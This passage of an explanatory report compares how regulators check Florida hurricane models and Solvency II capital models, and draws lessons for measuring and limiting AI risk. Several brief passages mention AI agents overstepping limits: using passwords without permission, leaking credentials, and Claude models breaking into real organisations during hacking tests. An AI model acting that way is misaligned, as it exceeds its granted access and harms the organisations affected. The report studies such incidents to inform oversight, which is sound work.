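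Firms get several chances to correct problems before the all-or-nothing vote, which makes it less harsh. They can fix a fault during the reviewers' visit or request another visit, although the reviewers are not allowed to tell them how to fix it. The commission's list of accepted models includes nine organisations since 1996. It leaves out rejected and withdrawn submissions, so it can't show how often the process has kept a bad model out of use.

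### Expiry and later changes

Acceptance under the 2025 standards will expire on 1 November 2029. The commission revises its hurricane standards every odd-numbered year, so a firm that wants to keep its model in use must have it reviewed again under newer standards and, usually, against more recent storms.

Acceptance covers one version of the model. A firm that finds any unreported difference between the accepted model and the one its clients are using must notify the commission without delay. The next steps depend on how much the difference changes the results.

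| Class | Effect on results | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type I | No change in any ZIP code's loss cost or in any probable maximum loss | The firm documents the difference and acceptance continues |
| Type II | Loss costs change by no more than 1% in any ZIP code, and probable maximum losses stay the same to three significant figures | The firm has 14 days to correct the model, or the commission suspends acceptance |
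| Type III | A larger change in even one ZIP code or one probable maximum loss | The commission suspends acceptance at once and withdraws it if the firm doesn't correct the model within 60 days |

The commission has separate procedures for planned updates, such as new ZIP code boundaries. Otherwise, firms have little freedom to improve the Florida part of an accepted model between reviews. An insurer may have to keep using a damage curve that its modeller could already improve, but the regulator knows which model produced the price.

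A regulator could classify changes to an AI system in the same way, by rerunning a fixed set of tests on each new version. But it couldn't use the 1 percent threshold. A hurricane model can run the same simulated storms before and after a change, so even a tiny difference shows up. An AI agent's behaviour varies from run to run. If it fails 3.1 percent of the time, as Claude Mythos 5.2 did in Anthropic's sandbox test, reducing the standard error to 1 percent of that rate would take about 310,000 independent scenarios, far more than that test used. A rule for AI would need a much wider threshold, or regulators would suspend systems because of random variation.

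### Seventy-five hurricanes in 125 years

The models simulate many thousands of years, but modelers estimate how often hurricanes happen from a much shorter record. The commission's reference set for Florida contains 75 hurricanes in 125 years. If the number of hurricanes follows a Poisson distribution, as the number of claims does in the classical credibility method, this count gives a range for the true return period (the average time between hurricanes).

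| Storms | Number in 125 years | Estimated return period | 95 percent range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All Florida hurricanes | 75 | 1.7 years | 1.3 to 2.1 years |
| Categories 3 to 5 | 32 | 3.9 years | 2.8 to 5.7 years |
| Category 5 | 3 | 42 years | 14 to 200 years |
| Any hurricane landfall in northeast Florida | 3 | 42 years | 14 to 200 years |

The range for three storms is wide because three or more would still occur 2.5 percent of the time if the expected number were 0.62, and three or fewer would occur just as often if it were 8.77. Dividing 125 years by these expected numbers gives an average of one storm about every 200 years and one about every 14 years.

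Suppose only Category 5 storms bring winds above 140 mph to the house in the earlier example, and their frequency is just as uncertain. The $600 average could then be anything from about $370 to $1,150. Simulating a million years instead of 10,000 would not narrow that range.

Nassau County, in the state's northeastern corner, shows the difference between the two kinds of error. The commission's reviewers specifically check the simulation's accuracy there. A firm can get its simulation error for the county below 2.5 percent, even though only three hurricanes have made landfall in the whole region in 125 years.

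Modellers can supplement the count with the physics of storms and the records of neighbouring states, and the commission checks that simulated landfalls fit those records too. Credibility theory calls this "other information", and it must get most of the weight, because under the square-root rule, with its standard of 1,082 claims, three storms would get a weight of only about 5 percent.

The Poisson assumption that hurricanes arrive independently may also be wrong. A Poisson process with the same average would produce about 41 years with exactly one hurricane and 15 with two or more, whereas the record has 31 and 20. This suggests that hurricanes may cluster in certain years, which would make very bad years more common, but the 125-year record is too short to be sure.

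As the climate changes, the old hurricane rate may no longer apply. The commission once rejected a five-year forecast of hurricane activity, but its current standards let a firm adjust the historical record for climate if it can justify the adjustment from the scientific literature. A firm that applies the adjustment only in its simulated storms must report those storms' frequencies with and without it.

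The commission also requires average modelled losses to be statistically consistent with average losses from the historical storms. This test is weak because losses vary widely from year to year. If the standard deviation of yearly losses is three times the average, the standard error over the 125-year record is 27 percent of the average, and the 95 percent margin is about 53 percent. A model whose losses were 50 percent too high could pass. Firms must also report the loss that Florida should expect to exceed only once in 10,000 years, a period 80 times as long as the record.

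### What acceptance proves

The law requires the commission to judge whether models are accurate or reliable, but doesn't define either word. The commission defines a reliable model as one that gives statistically similar results each time, without inherent or known bias. It defines an accurate model as one that meets the commission's standards, and notes that accuracy can't necessarily mean that a model "conforms exactly to known facts". This definition of accuracy is circular, because any model the commission accepts counts as accurate. But it is hard to see what independent measure the commission could use, since checking the frequency of Category 5 storms directly would take centuries.

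The accepted models can be compared with each other. They use much the same hurricane history, so large disagreements would show how much the results depend on the modellers' choices. But the commission reviews each model separately, and none of its standards requires the models to agree. Insurance Journal reports that insurers used to have to choose a single model, and that some people in the industry worried this could skew rate requests. A 2023 law lets insurers average two or more accepted models, which suggests that the models give different results.

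Averaging can reduce errors particular to one model, but it won't remove an error the models share because they were all fitted to the same 125 years of data. A choice of models also gives the insurer some room to pick the result it prefers. If two accepted models put the hurricane cost of a house at $600 and $900, an insurer that wants a higher price can pick the second and truthfully say that the commission has accepted it.

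The commission was short of experts when it adopted the current standards. On 1 November 2025, four days after the vote, five of its twelve seats were vacant, including those for a statistician, a meteorologist and a computer scientist. Florida's chief financial officer appoints all five members, whose terms end with the officer's, so the seats can all become vacant at once. The professional team still had statisticians and meteorologists, but they only advise the commission. The remaining commissioners included senior officials of Citizens and the state's hurricane catastrophe fund, both of which have a financial interest in hurricane estimates.

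Despite these weaknesses, Florida's system gives a regulator far more evidence than a vendor's assurance. Outside experts have seen the code and watched the model run, named people have certified its parts, and the firm has had to compare its results with real claims. These checks cannot determine how often the worst storms will come, but they can catch software faults, implausible damage curves and hidden adjustments, which would otherwise add to that uncertainty.

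### When the modellers use AI

Two of the three new standards concern AI, which the commission defines as machine-learning models that process or generate text, code, data, images, audio or video. One requires a firm to document its policy on using AI to project Florida's hurricane losses. The firm must also record which kinds of AI it used and for which tasks, how it collected data and trained the models, and how it measured their effectiveness. The other standard covers AI in software engineering, and reviewers will examine the firm's policy and procedures for using it. The firm can discuss any details that are trade secrets at the closed meeting.

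The general AI standard doesn't limit how much of a model AI may produce or set a minimum performance for the AI. An AI-written component still has to satisfy the other standards, so the firm has the same protection against a bad one as it would if a person had written it. This approach is sensible when reviewers can test the output. It would work less well if AI introduced an error in how the model handles rare storms, because there are few claims to compare with the model's results.

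### Risk models for AI

Several researchers have tried to build the equivalent of a catastrophe model for AI. SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, described a six-step method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). The analyst defines a scenario, breaks it into measurable parts, and estimates the risk without AI. The analyst then chooses indicators of what an AI model can do, such as benchmark scores, and estimates how each part of the scenario changes with those scores. Finally, a simulation combines the parts into an estimate, such as a 5 percent chance of losses above a certain amount in a year.

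SaferAI applied the method to hacking in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which contains nine risk models. Each one divides an attack into stages and estimates how AI affects the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the harm they do. The inputs include scores on two hacking benchmarks and estimates from both human experts and language models that simulate experts. The results suggest that AI makes attacks faster, more effective and able to reach more targets, though the estimates have wide uncertainty.

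The arithmetic resembles that of a hurricane model. Suppose 50 groups each make ten attacks a year, 4 percent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected loss is:

50 × 10 × 0.04 × $2 million = $40 million a year

If AI raises the number of groups and the attacks per group by 20 percent each, the success rate by 25 percent and the cost by 10 percent, the loss nearly doubles, to $79 million. Errors multiply in the same way. If each of the four factors could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, the total could be wrong by a factor of about four. If the experts share a bias that pushes every factor the same way, the total could be wrong by a factor of 16.

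*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter et al., 2025) addresses the earlier problem that analysts may not have thought of the worst events at all. Hurricane modellers already know what kind of event they need to model. People who infer future dangers only from past ones leave unprecedented disasters out of their models, which in effect gives those disasters a probability of zero. Florida's insurers made a milder version of this mistake before Hurricane Andrew.

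The proposed remedy is to have one group write accounts of possible AI catastrophes while insurance underwriters separately estimate how likely each one is and how much it would cost. Decision-makers then combine the estimates. The mathematics treats catastrophes as random jumps in losses. In a simple version, if a type of event happens at an average rate of λ per year and causes average damage D, it adds λ × D to the expected yearly loss. The analysis supports keeping the two groups independent, studying several kinds of risk in parallel, and including enough causal detail in the accounts to show what might prevent the harm. The value of this procedure depends on the scenarios and numbers that people put into it.

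Florida's tests would be a useful first screen for both approaches, judging by their published methods.

| Florida test | SaferAI's hacking models | Dark speculation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documentation and signed certification | Could pass | Could pass |
| Simulation error below 2.5% | Could pass with enough runs | Could pass with enough runs |
| Joint sensitivity test | Could pass | Could pass once underwriters have set the inputs |
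| Logical relationships | Could pass in part | Could pass in part |
| Individually sound components | Could pass where trials can measure a stage of an attack | Hard to show for events without precedent |
| Replication of known losses | Could pass in part, for familiar kinds of attack | Could not pass for catastrophes that have never happened |

The logical tests are harder to write for AI than for houses. Adding storm shutters to a house shouldn't increase its expected hurricane loss. The expected loss from an AI model doesn't necessarily rise with its benchmark score, because a more capable model may help defenders as well as attackers. Scores also stop being informative once models solve nearly every problem in a benchmark. Unlike a damage curve for wind, an AI loss estimate also has to allow for attackers who adapt.

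For familiar crimes such as ransomware, a regulator could go beyond Florida's replication test by requiring the modeller to file a forecast of next year's attacks and losses, then comparing it with what victims and insurers report. The comparison would be rough because many victims never report an attack, but the modeller could not have fitted the forecast to the results. For an AI catastrophe without precedent, the regulator could check only the earlier stages, such as whether an AI model can complete a particular step of the attack in a controlled trial. Any estimate of the probability that all the stages would succeed together would still rest on judgement.

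## Capital models: proving the size of a one-in-200-year loss

In the year a hurricane strikes, an insurer's investments may also lose value, a reinsurer may fail to pay, and courts may award more than the insurer expected on old claims. A capital model combines these risks into one figure, the annual loss that the insurer should exceed in only one year in 200.

### How Solvency II sets the figure

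Solvency II, the European Union's law on insurers' finances, took effect in January 2016, and the UK kept a version of it after leaving the EU. The law's central rule is that an insurer must hold enough capital to cover its losses over one year with 99.5 percent probability, as quoted in advice on capital models from CEIOPS (2009), the committee of national supervisors that preceded EIOPA. The loss is the fall in the insurer's "own funds", roughly its assets minus its liabilities, and the 99.5th percentile of that loss is called the value at risk. The calculation covers insurance claims, investments, unpaid debts and operational failures, but not bad strategy or reputational damage.

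An insurer with an approved internal model might simulate 100,000 possible years and read off the loss in the 500th-worst. Other insurers use the standard formula, which gives each type of risk its own capital charge and then combines the charges. For two risks with charges A and B and a correlation r between them:

Total = √(A² + B² + 2rAB)

If each charge is £100 million and r is 0.25, the total is £158 million instead of £200 million, because the two risks will seldom both produce their worst losses in the same year. If r is really 0.5, the total should be £173 million. An internal model also needs an assumption about how risks move together, and extreme years are too rare to measure the relationship well.

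The shape of the distribution can matter even more. Suppose an insurer's yearly results have a standard deviation of £100 million. Under a bell curve, the one-in-200-year result is £258 million below average. Under a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation but with more extreme years, it is £326 million below. A £258 million shortfall then happens about once in 91 years. The one-in-20-year shortfalls are similar, at £164 million under the bell curve and £151 million under the t distribution, so the insurer can hardly tell from a decade of results which curve is right.

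### Six tests for an internal model

An insurer that wants to use its own model must submit documentary evidence that the model passes the six tests in Articles 120 to 125 of the Solvency II directive.

| Test | What the insurer must show | Typical evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use (Article 120) | The model plays an important role in running the firm | Records of decisions that relied on it; directors who can explain its weaknesses |
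| Statistical quality (121) | Methods are sound, assumptions realistic, and data accurate, complete and appropriate | A written justification of the assumptions; data updated at least yearly |
| Calibration (122) | Policyholders get protection equal to 99.5 percent over one year | A capital figure taken from the model's own distribution, or proof that another measure is equivalent |
| Profit and loss attribution (123) | The model's risk categories explain actual results | A yearly breakdown of profits and losses for each major business unit |
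| Validation (124) | The model still suits the firm's risks | Independent review, comparison with experience, and sensitivity tests |
| Documentation (125) | The firm has recorded how the model works and where it fails | The theory, the assumptions, a history of major changes, and the circumstances in which the model does not work |

The use test relies on an insurer's self-interest. An insurer that sets prices and buys reinsurance using its model loses money when the model is wrong, so it has a reason to keep the model accurate. An insurer that kept one model for the regulator and a more cautious one for its own decisions would fail the test. The UK's insurance regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), may question a firm's non-executive directors to see whether they understand the model. The PRA's *Solvency II* (2016), a statement of what it expects from firms, says directors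 don't have to be modelling experts but should be able to explain the judgements that most affect the result. The test gives less protection when managers believe an optimistic model.

Article 121, *Statistical quality standards*, puts the burden of proof on the insurer. It prescribes no method, but the insurer must be able to justify its assumptions to the supervisor, and its model must cover every material risk. The PRA treats this justification as separate from the regular validation that people independent of the model's development and operation must carry out.

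Attribution is the test most likely to reveal a missing risk. Suppose an insurer expected a £40 million profit and made a £10 million loss. It traces £30 million of the shortfall to storms and £5 million to falling bond prices, but can't connect the other £15 million to any category in its model. The unexplained £15 million is evidence that the model leaves something out, and the insurer can get this evidence from an ordinary bad year, without waiting for a one-in-200-year loss.

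### From all-or-nothing approval to capital add-ons

In 2016, the PRA held that it could approve a model only if the model met every test. It could not make an "on-balance" judgement, so an excellent hurricane component could not make up for badly justified investment assumptions. Some firms had offered to add a general margin to their results to cover weaknesses they could not fix in time. The PRA accepted that an adjustment might help a specific part of a model meet a test, but it would not let a general margin excuse a failed test. It also told applicants to have an alternative ready, since a firm whose application fails still needs a capital figure.

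This rule gave firms a strong reason to fix every flaw, but also a reason not to disclose small ones. A firm whose model was rejected might have to use a standard formula that suited its risks less well than the flawed model did.

The UK relaxed the rule in 2024. The Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA's) *PS2/24* (2024) reduced the number of prescriptive requirements and introduced two safeguards for models with known weaknesses. The regulator can now approve such a model but require extra capital (a capital add-on), or restrict how the firm uses the model or runs its business. Under the PRA's *Applications for Permission to Use Full and Partial Internal Models*, an applicant must either show that it meets every requirement or identify the ones it does not meet and explain why. The safeguards must ensure that the firm still meets the 99.5 percent standard, according to the PRA's *Solvency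 II* (2024), the updated version of the 2016 statement.

*Solvency II* (2024), the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) policy on capital add-ons, describes how the regulator corrects a model for a weakness and adds the difference to the firm's capital requirement. If a model that omits one type of cyberattack gives a requirement of £500 million, and including that attack raises the figure to £530 million, the add-on is £30 million, or 6 percent. The PRA expects add-ons for such residual weaknesses to total less than 10 percent of the requirement. If the gap is 15 percent or more, it expects to treat the deviation as significant, and it won't use an add-on to approve a new model with a significant deviation. A firm generally can't reduce the add-on by showing that other parts of the model are too cautious.

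Add-ons make it easier for a firm to admit a flaw, but they only work for flaws whose effect someone can estimate. The PRA first proposed making firms disclose these add-ons, then dropped the idea because the weaknesses were minor and it would publish a summary, so outsiders learn less than it first intended.

### What ten years without a breach prove

A backtest checks a capital model by comparing its past predictions with what happened. A breach is a year in which the insurer loses more than the model's one-in-200-year figure. If each year has an independent chance p of a breach, the chance of ten years without one is (1 − p)¹⁰, the same formula as for clean test runs.

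| True chance of a breach each year | Chance of ten years without one |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 200 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 50 | 82% |
| 1 in 20 | 60% |

Solvency II has been in force for ten complete years. An insurer with only enough capital for a one-in-50-year loss had about an 82 percent chance of getting through them without a loss larger than its capital. Suppose a supervisor initially thinks a model is equally likely to be a true one-in-200 model or a one-in-50 model. Ten years without such a loss lower the probability that it is the one-in-50 model from 50 percent to 46 percent. Ruling out a one-in-50 model with 95 percent confidence would take 149 years without such a loss.

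Pooling results from many insurers adds less evidence than the number of results suggests, because insurers own similar bonds and cover the same storms. A hundred insurers produce 1,000 yearly results in a decade, with about five breaches expected if all the models are right and 20 if each model's estimate is really a one-in-50 loss. If the results were independent, that would be enough to tell the difference. But a single crash could cause most of the breaches in a century, so a decade without one provides little evidence about any of the models.

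### What supervisors rely on instead

In a stress test, the supervisor specifies a disaster and each firm calculates what it would lose. *Insurance Supervision* (Truran and Khan, 2026), a January letter from two PRA directors to chief executives, described a life insurance test with results published in November 2025 and announced a May 2026 exercise for general insurers that would simulate a market-wide crisis over three weeks. Such tests show whether a firm could survive a particular event and whether its staff would know what to do, but not whether to expect that event once in 50 years or once in 500.

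Supervisors also compare firms with each other. They can require insurers to run their models on the same benchmark portfolio, using outside data, and ask about any result that is far from the rest. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has numerical indicators for risks that are similar across firms, but an unusual result leads to a closer look rather than automatic failure. The PRA also expects insurers with internal models and substantial non-life business to report the capital that the standard formula would have required, as set out in *Solvency II*, its statement on monitoring models over time. Comparing firms, like averaging hurricane models, does not correct an error they all share, and it may encourage them to copy each other's assumptions.

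An insurer also needs permission for a major change to its model and has to report smaller ones every quarter. To stop a firm from splitting a major change into small pieces, the PRA suggests adding up the absolute sizes of the small changes. For example, changes that move required capital by −3, +2, −3 and −3 percent reduce it by only about 7 percent overall, but they count as 11 percent, so a firm whose threshold for a major change is 10 percent has to apply for permission.

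The current guidance weakens this control by letting firms restart the running total of changes each year. With a 10 percent threshold, a firm could cut its capital requirement by 9 percent a year for three years, a total of about 25 percent, without crossing the threshold. Other triggers, such as a change of method, might still apply. Since year-end 2025, firms have also had to explain each year why their required capital has changed.

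### Drift towards lower capital

The PRA worries about model drift, the risk that a model's capital figure will reflect a firm's real risks less accurately over time. In a 2016 speech quoted by the law firm Cooley, Chris Moulder, then the PRA's director of general insurance, feared that firms would revisit the parts of their models that were too cautious but not the parts that weren't cautious enough.

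A model can get worse this way even if every change is correct. Suppose a model's £500 million total is right because one part is £20 million too high and another is £20 million too low. If the firm corrects only the first, the total falls to £480 million, which is too low. The regulator could examine that change, find it justified and approve it. Researchers have measured a similar bias towards lower figures in banks' own risk models.

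The Bank of England's *How does the Prudential Regulation Authority check that insurance firms are ensuring* (2020) reports that from 2016 to 2018, capital requirements from internal models grew much less than related measures such as standard-formula capital, especially at life insurers. Most of the difference had innocent explanations, including restructured businesses and new reinsurance. But life insurers had also significantly reduced their typical allowance for credit-spread risk, the risk that corporate bonds lose value relative to safer ones, and the reasons were unclear. At general insurers, the PRA found signs of drift in weakened assumptions about insurance risk, which it raised with individual firms. The evidence shows that approved models can change in insurers' favour, though not that the industry as a whole was short of capital.

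Regulators have since concentrated on one assumption, the profit a general insurer expects to make from its policies. Expected profit reduces required capital because it absorbs part of a loss. If an insurer's one-in-200-year result is £300 million below average and it expects an average profit of £50 million, it needs £250 million. If its policies actually break even on average, it needs £300 million. FIN's *PRA publishes letter to CROs on underwriting profit allowed in firms' IMs* summarises a 2023 review in which the PRA found that only a limited number of firms had thoroughly tested how this assumption affected their capital. In January 2026, Truran and Khan were still concerned that some firms assumed better results than their records supported.

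Backtesting is more useful for checking expected profit than the one-in-200-year loss, because expected profit is an average. An insurer that has assumed a 5 percent profit every year but broken even over a decade should explain the difference. A supervisor can't observe the one-in-200-year loss, but can test many of the ordinary assumptions used to estimate it.

Most UK insurers hold enough capital to absorb moderate model errors. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRA secondary competitiveness and growth objectives report 2025/26* puts the median insurer's capital at the end of 2025 at 201 percent of the requirement in life insurance and 222.6 percent in non-life. These ratios also depend on the models. If the median life insurer's true requirement were 25 percent higher, its ratio would be 161 percent.

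### AIG's 99.85 percent

The American insurance group AIG shows how a model can produce a very confident estimate of the wrong risk. Before the 2008 financial crisis, its subsidiary AIG Financial Products sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay the buyer if a debt defaults. By the end of 2007, these swaps covered about $78 billion of the safest slices of complex securities, many of them backed by US mortgages. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, the company's model had indicated with 99.85 percent confidence that the owners of these slices would never suffer real economic losses, even in a recession as bad as any since the Second World War.

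The model estimated defaults, but the contracts could also require AIG to hand over cash as collateral when the securities lost market value or when AIG's own credit rating fell. Both happened in 2008, long before anyone knew how many of the mortgages would be repaid. AIG could not raise the cash, and on 16 September the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion. AIG would have needed the rescue even if the 99.85 percent figure had been exactly right.

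No insurance regulator reviewed the model. AIG Financial Products was not a licensed insurer, and its swaps did not legally count as insurance, so the state regulators who supervised AIG's insurance companies had no authority over the swaps. A federal agency that normally oversaw savings banks was responsible for the whole group, but it recognised the danger too late.

Solvency II's tests might have helped, because an insurer's model has to cover every material risk, and a reviewer who read the contracts could have asked where the model allowed for collateral. Profit and loss attribution would also have exposed the gap, since AIG reported $11.5 billion of valuation losses on the swaps for 2007, from a cause the model ignored. But that warning would have come too late, because AIG had stopped selling most of these swaps around the end of 2005. Insurance supervision also didn't prevent AIG's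 regulated life insurers from losing more than $20 billion in 2008 by lending out securities and investing the proceeds in mortgage debt.

### Numerical limits for AI risk

AI has no equivalent of the 99.5 percent rule. Developers mostly use capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards when a model can do something dangerous, such as give useful help with a biological weapon. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) examine limiting the likelihood and severity of harm directly. For example, a system might not be allowed to raise the chance of a certain amount of criminal damage by more than a certain number of percentage points.

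Other industries have limits of this kind. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Under a principle common in such industries, an operator whose risk falls between two limits must keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

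The best argument for a numerical limit is that it is set before the risk is estimated. A company that has already built an AI model has a strong incentive to judge the model's risk acceptable, however large it is. A limit in common units, such as expected deaths, also lets a regulator compare the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it leaves developers free to find the cheapest safeguards.

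But a fixed limit also increases the temptation to produce a low estimate, which is easy to do because estimates of AI risk rest on so little data. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each stage of a possible attack to a different assessor, which would make it harder for any one assessor to aim for a convenient total. They conclude that risk limits should for now inform decisions but not determine them, and should mainly help companies decide where to set their capability thresholds. Under Solvency II, by contrast, the model's figure directly sets an insurer's required capital.

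Later proposals disagree more about who should set a limit than about its form. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues that regulators should set it through a democratic process, and gives the example of a 10 percent yearly limit on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that without a level of risk society has accepted, developers can use the terms of safety engineering for thresholds that nobody can verify. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major jurisdiction has yet set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves developers to define their own.

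Copying the one-in-200-year rule for AI would be a mistake. Suppose an AI system has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe and otherwise does no harm. Its one-in-200-year loss is zero, because 99.9 percent of years are harmless. Expected harm, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends for risks from misuse, does count the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. But a certain loss of $1 billion every year has the same expected harm, and most people would consider that a very different danger. A regulator could deal with both problems by setting limits for several levels of harm, with a lower permitted probability for each higher level.

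The rule also applies to each insurer separately, so among 200 insurers it allows an average of one breach a year. When an insurer fails, its policyholders can often get some compensation. If ten AI developers each had an independent 0.5 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 5 percent a year. The limit on each developer's risk therefore has to be derived from a limit on the risk from all of them together.

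Another difficulty is choosing what to compare a new model with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers use inconsistent baselines. Suppose a rule lets each new model add up to $20 million a year to expected cybercrime losses, compared with the models already available. Ten models in a row could each add $15 million and pass, while expected annual losses rose by $150 million. The PRA's method of adding up small changes would solve this, provided the running total did not restart with each release.

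Even a generous limit would be hard to backtest. Ruling out a yearly risk above 10 percent takes 29 years without an incident, and developers replace their models within months. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a workbook that adapts methods from nuclear power and aerospace and combines the results into overall risk estimates. A regulator could compare these estimates with the limit, but they would depend on the same scarce evidence.

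### Use and attribution tests for AI developers

A regulator could apply a use test to AI developers now, without agreeing on a numerical limit. The developer would have to show that it uses the estimate from its safety case to decide when to release a model, how much to spend on security and what its own staff may do with the model. Board records showing that the company delayed or restricted a release because of the estimate would be good evidence. If the estimate had never changed a decision, the regulator would have reason to think the developer had produced it only for the filing. The developer would also need to recalculate the estimate as often as it makes such decisions, including before it uses a new model internally.

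The incentive would be weaker than in insurance. An insurer that underestimates its risks pays the claims, up to the limit of its capital. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on other people, so a developer could use a low estimate in all its own decisions and still profit from it.

An attribution test would probably be more valuable, because it turns minor incidents into evidence about the risk model. Each year, the developer would assign every incident to one of the model's pathways and compare the counts with its forecast. If it had forecast 20 cases of agents using passwords without permission and found 45, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference, since a Poisson count with a mean of 20 has a standard deviation of only about 4.5. Incidents that fit no pathway would matter even more, and the developer would have to add a pathway for them before its next filing.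 For example, a risk model that covered only criminal users and deliberately deceptive AI would not have covered the Claude models that broke into real organisations during hacking tests.

The number of incidents found depends on how hard the developer looks, so the test would need a minimum standard for the search as well as a common definition of an incident.

Capital add-ons are harder to transfer to AI. If a developer claims that an agent leaks passwords in no more than one task in 100,000, and a known weakness in the tests could hide half the leaks, the regulator could require test results that support one in 200,000. This requires an estimate of how many leaks the weakness could hide. Without one, the regulator can still use the UK's other safeguard, a restriction on use. For example, if a developer has no evidence of how its agent behaves with an administrator's passwords, the regulator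 can allow the agent to work only without them until that evidence exists.

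## Expert judgement: when there is too little data

Every capital model contains numbers that have to be set by judgement because nobody can measure them, such as the chance that two markets crash together in an extreme year. Regulators accept judgement most readily for new kinds of cover, very rare events and promises that run for decades, where the alternative is no estimate at all.

Regulators who accept expert judgement want to be able to check it later. Solvency II requires assumptions to come from people with relevant knowledge and experience of the risk, and the insurer has to tell whoever uses an assumption how reliable it is. EIOPA's guidelines on internal models add that the insurer should document its reasoning and explain any gap between an important assumption and what then happened. A range matters as much as the best estimate, because a supervisor who is told only that a loss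 will probably be £100 million can't tell whether £150 million would be a surprise. Where a mistake is expensive to correct, the regulator may also require a safety margin.

Florida's hurricane rules left less room for opinion. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Report of Activities as of November 1, 2006* (2006) let modellers use peer-reviewed atmospheric science to justify changes to the official list of past storms, and barred models biased towards high or low results. Under those rules, Risk Management Solutions (RMS), a California firm that leased hurricane software to insurers worldwide, submitted a model that relied on expert elicitation, a structured procedure for turning specialists' judgements into numbers.

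### Four scientists in Bermuda

Hurricane modellers had traditionally assumed that US landfalls would continue at their average rate since about 1900, 1.7 a year. Then the 2004 and 2005 seasons cost insurers more than $80 billion. *Atlantic basin, U.S. and Caribbean landfall activity rates over the 2006–2010 period* (Lonfat, Boissonnade and Muir-Wood, 2007) is the modelling firm RMS's own account of its response. RMS thought the long-term average was out of date because the Atlantic had produced 8.2 hurricanes a year since 1995, compared with 6.1 since 1950, so it wanted a rate for the next five years.

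In October 2005, RMS brought together Jim Elsner, Kerry Emanuel, Tom Knutson and Mark Saunders, all of whom studied hurricanes or the climate. It asked them how many hurricanes to expect from 2006 to 2010 in the Atlantic, at the US coast and in the Caribbean, and how long the active period would last. RMS supplied the storm records, an analyst to run calculations on request, and a mediator.

For the Atlantic as a whole, the scientists gave 90 percent of the weight to the years since 1995 and 10 percent to the record since 1950. For strong hurricanes (Categories 3 to 5), this gives 0.9 × 4.1 + 0.1 × 2.7, or just under four a year. The recent period contained about 45 such storms, so the square-root rule would give it a weight of only about 20 percent. The scientists had physical reasons to discount the older years, but they chose the 90 percent figure by judgement.

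Each scientist gave the probability that US hurricane landfalls would exceed various benchmarks, such as the average since 1900. RMS converted each scientist's answers into a yearly rate and averaged the rates. The result was about 2.1 hurricanes a year, including 0.9 strong ones, compared with long-term averages of 1.7 and 0.7. Other ways of averaging changed the result by only a few percent.

RMS checked the figure for strong storms in a second way. Since 1950, about 27 percent of strong Atlantic hurricanes had hit the US at that strength, and 27 percent of 3.9 strong hurricanes a year is about one. But from 1995 to 2003 the share was only about 10 percent, which would have given 0.4 a year, well below the long-term average. RMS expected the share to return to normal, as it had begun to do in 2004. Still, the check took the number of storms from recent years and the share that hit the US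 from the long record. Using the long record for the number, or recent years for the share, would have lowered the answer.

The close agreement among the scientists was also weaker evidence than it looked. An earlier conference paper, *Atlantic Basin, US and Caribbean Landfall Activity Rates over the 2006-2010 Period* (Boissonnade, Muir-Wood and Lonfat), recommended assembling experts with different opinions when theories conflict. But all four scientists belonged to the camp that thought hurricane activity was rising and that computers could forecast it, according to a newspaper investigation, *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model* (St. John, 2010). Elsner told St. John, "We were just winging it." He had wanted to discuss where the storms would go, because his research suggested a shift north towards the Carolinas, but the facilitator said there was no time. RMS later assigned much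 of the increase to Florida.

### What Florida's reviewers could not verify

The new rates raised modelled losses by about 40 percent nationally. St. John reports that A.M. Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, adopted the five-year view in December 2005, before RMS had released the finished model. On that view, the industry needed another $82 billion.

Howard Eagelfeld, a member of the commission, told Claims Journal that Florida's professional team could not verify that the elicitation was an acceptable technique. The team was concerned about how RMS had chosen the scientists, some of the questions RMS had asked them, and RMS's use of years with warm seas. St. John obtained a draft of the team's report, which said the change failed tests of credibility and bias.

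A reviewer can compare a simulated wind with a measured one, or a damage curve with claims, but can't rerun an expert panel's discussion. The closest check is to put the same questions to a different panel, as RMS did with seven scientists in October 2006. Their answers matched the first panel's to within 1 or 2 percent on most measures, but three of the seven had sat on the first panel, and RMS had organised both.

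RMS could have asked for a second visit or taken its case to the full commission. But it withdrew the model in May 2007, so the commission never reviewed it, as Colodny Fass' *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology June 21 Meeting Recap* (2007) notes. In June the commission accepted a version based on the average since 1900. RMS kept recommending the five-year rates to insurers for managing their risk, according to Hays' *RMS Revised Storm Model Gets Florida Okay* (2007).

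Consumer groups complained that only Florida and Georgia had rejected the five-year models. Florida's rejection did not bind insurers or the state's rate regulator at the time, and reinsurers were already charging Florida insurers based on the new numbers. St. John reports that Allstate raised the loss estimates from its long-term model by 41 percent and mentioned the adjustment only briefly in a 4,000-page filing.

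RMS replied, reasonably, that researchers widely agreed the Atlantic had become more active and would stay that way for a decade. Using the long-term average was therefore also a judgement, and the firm thought that average was dangerously low. But Florida's rules put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to depart from the historical record, and RMS could not meet it.

### Four landfalls instead of eleven

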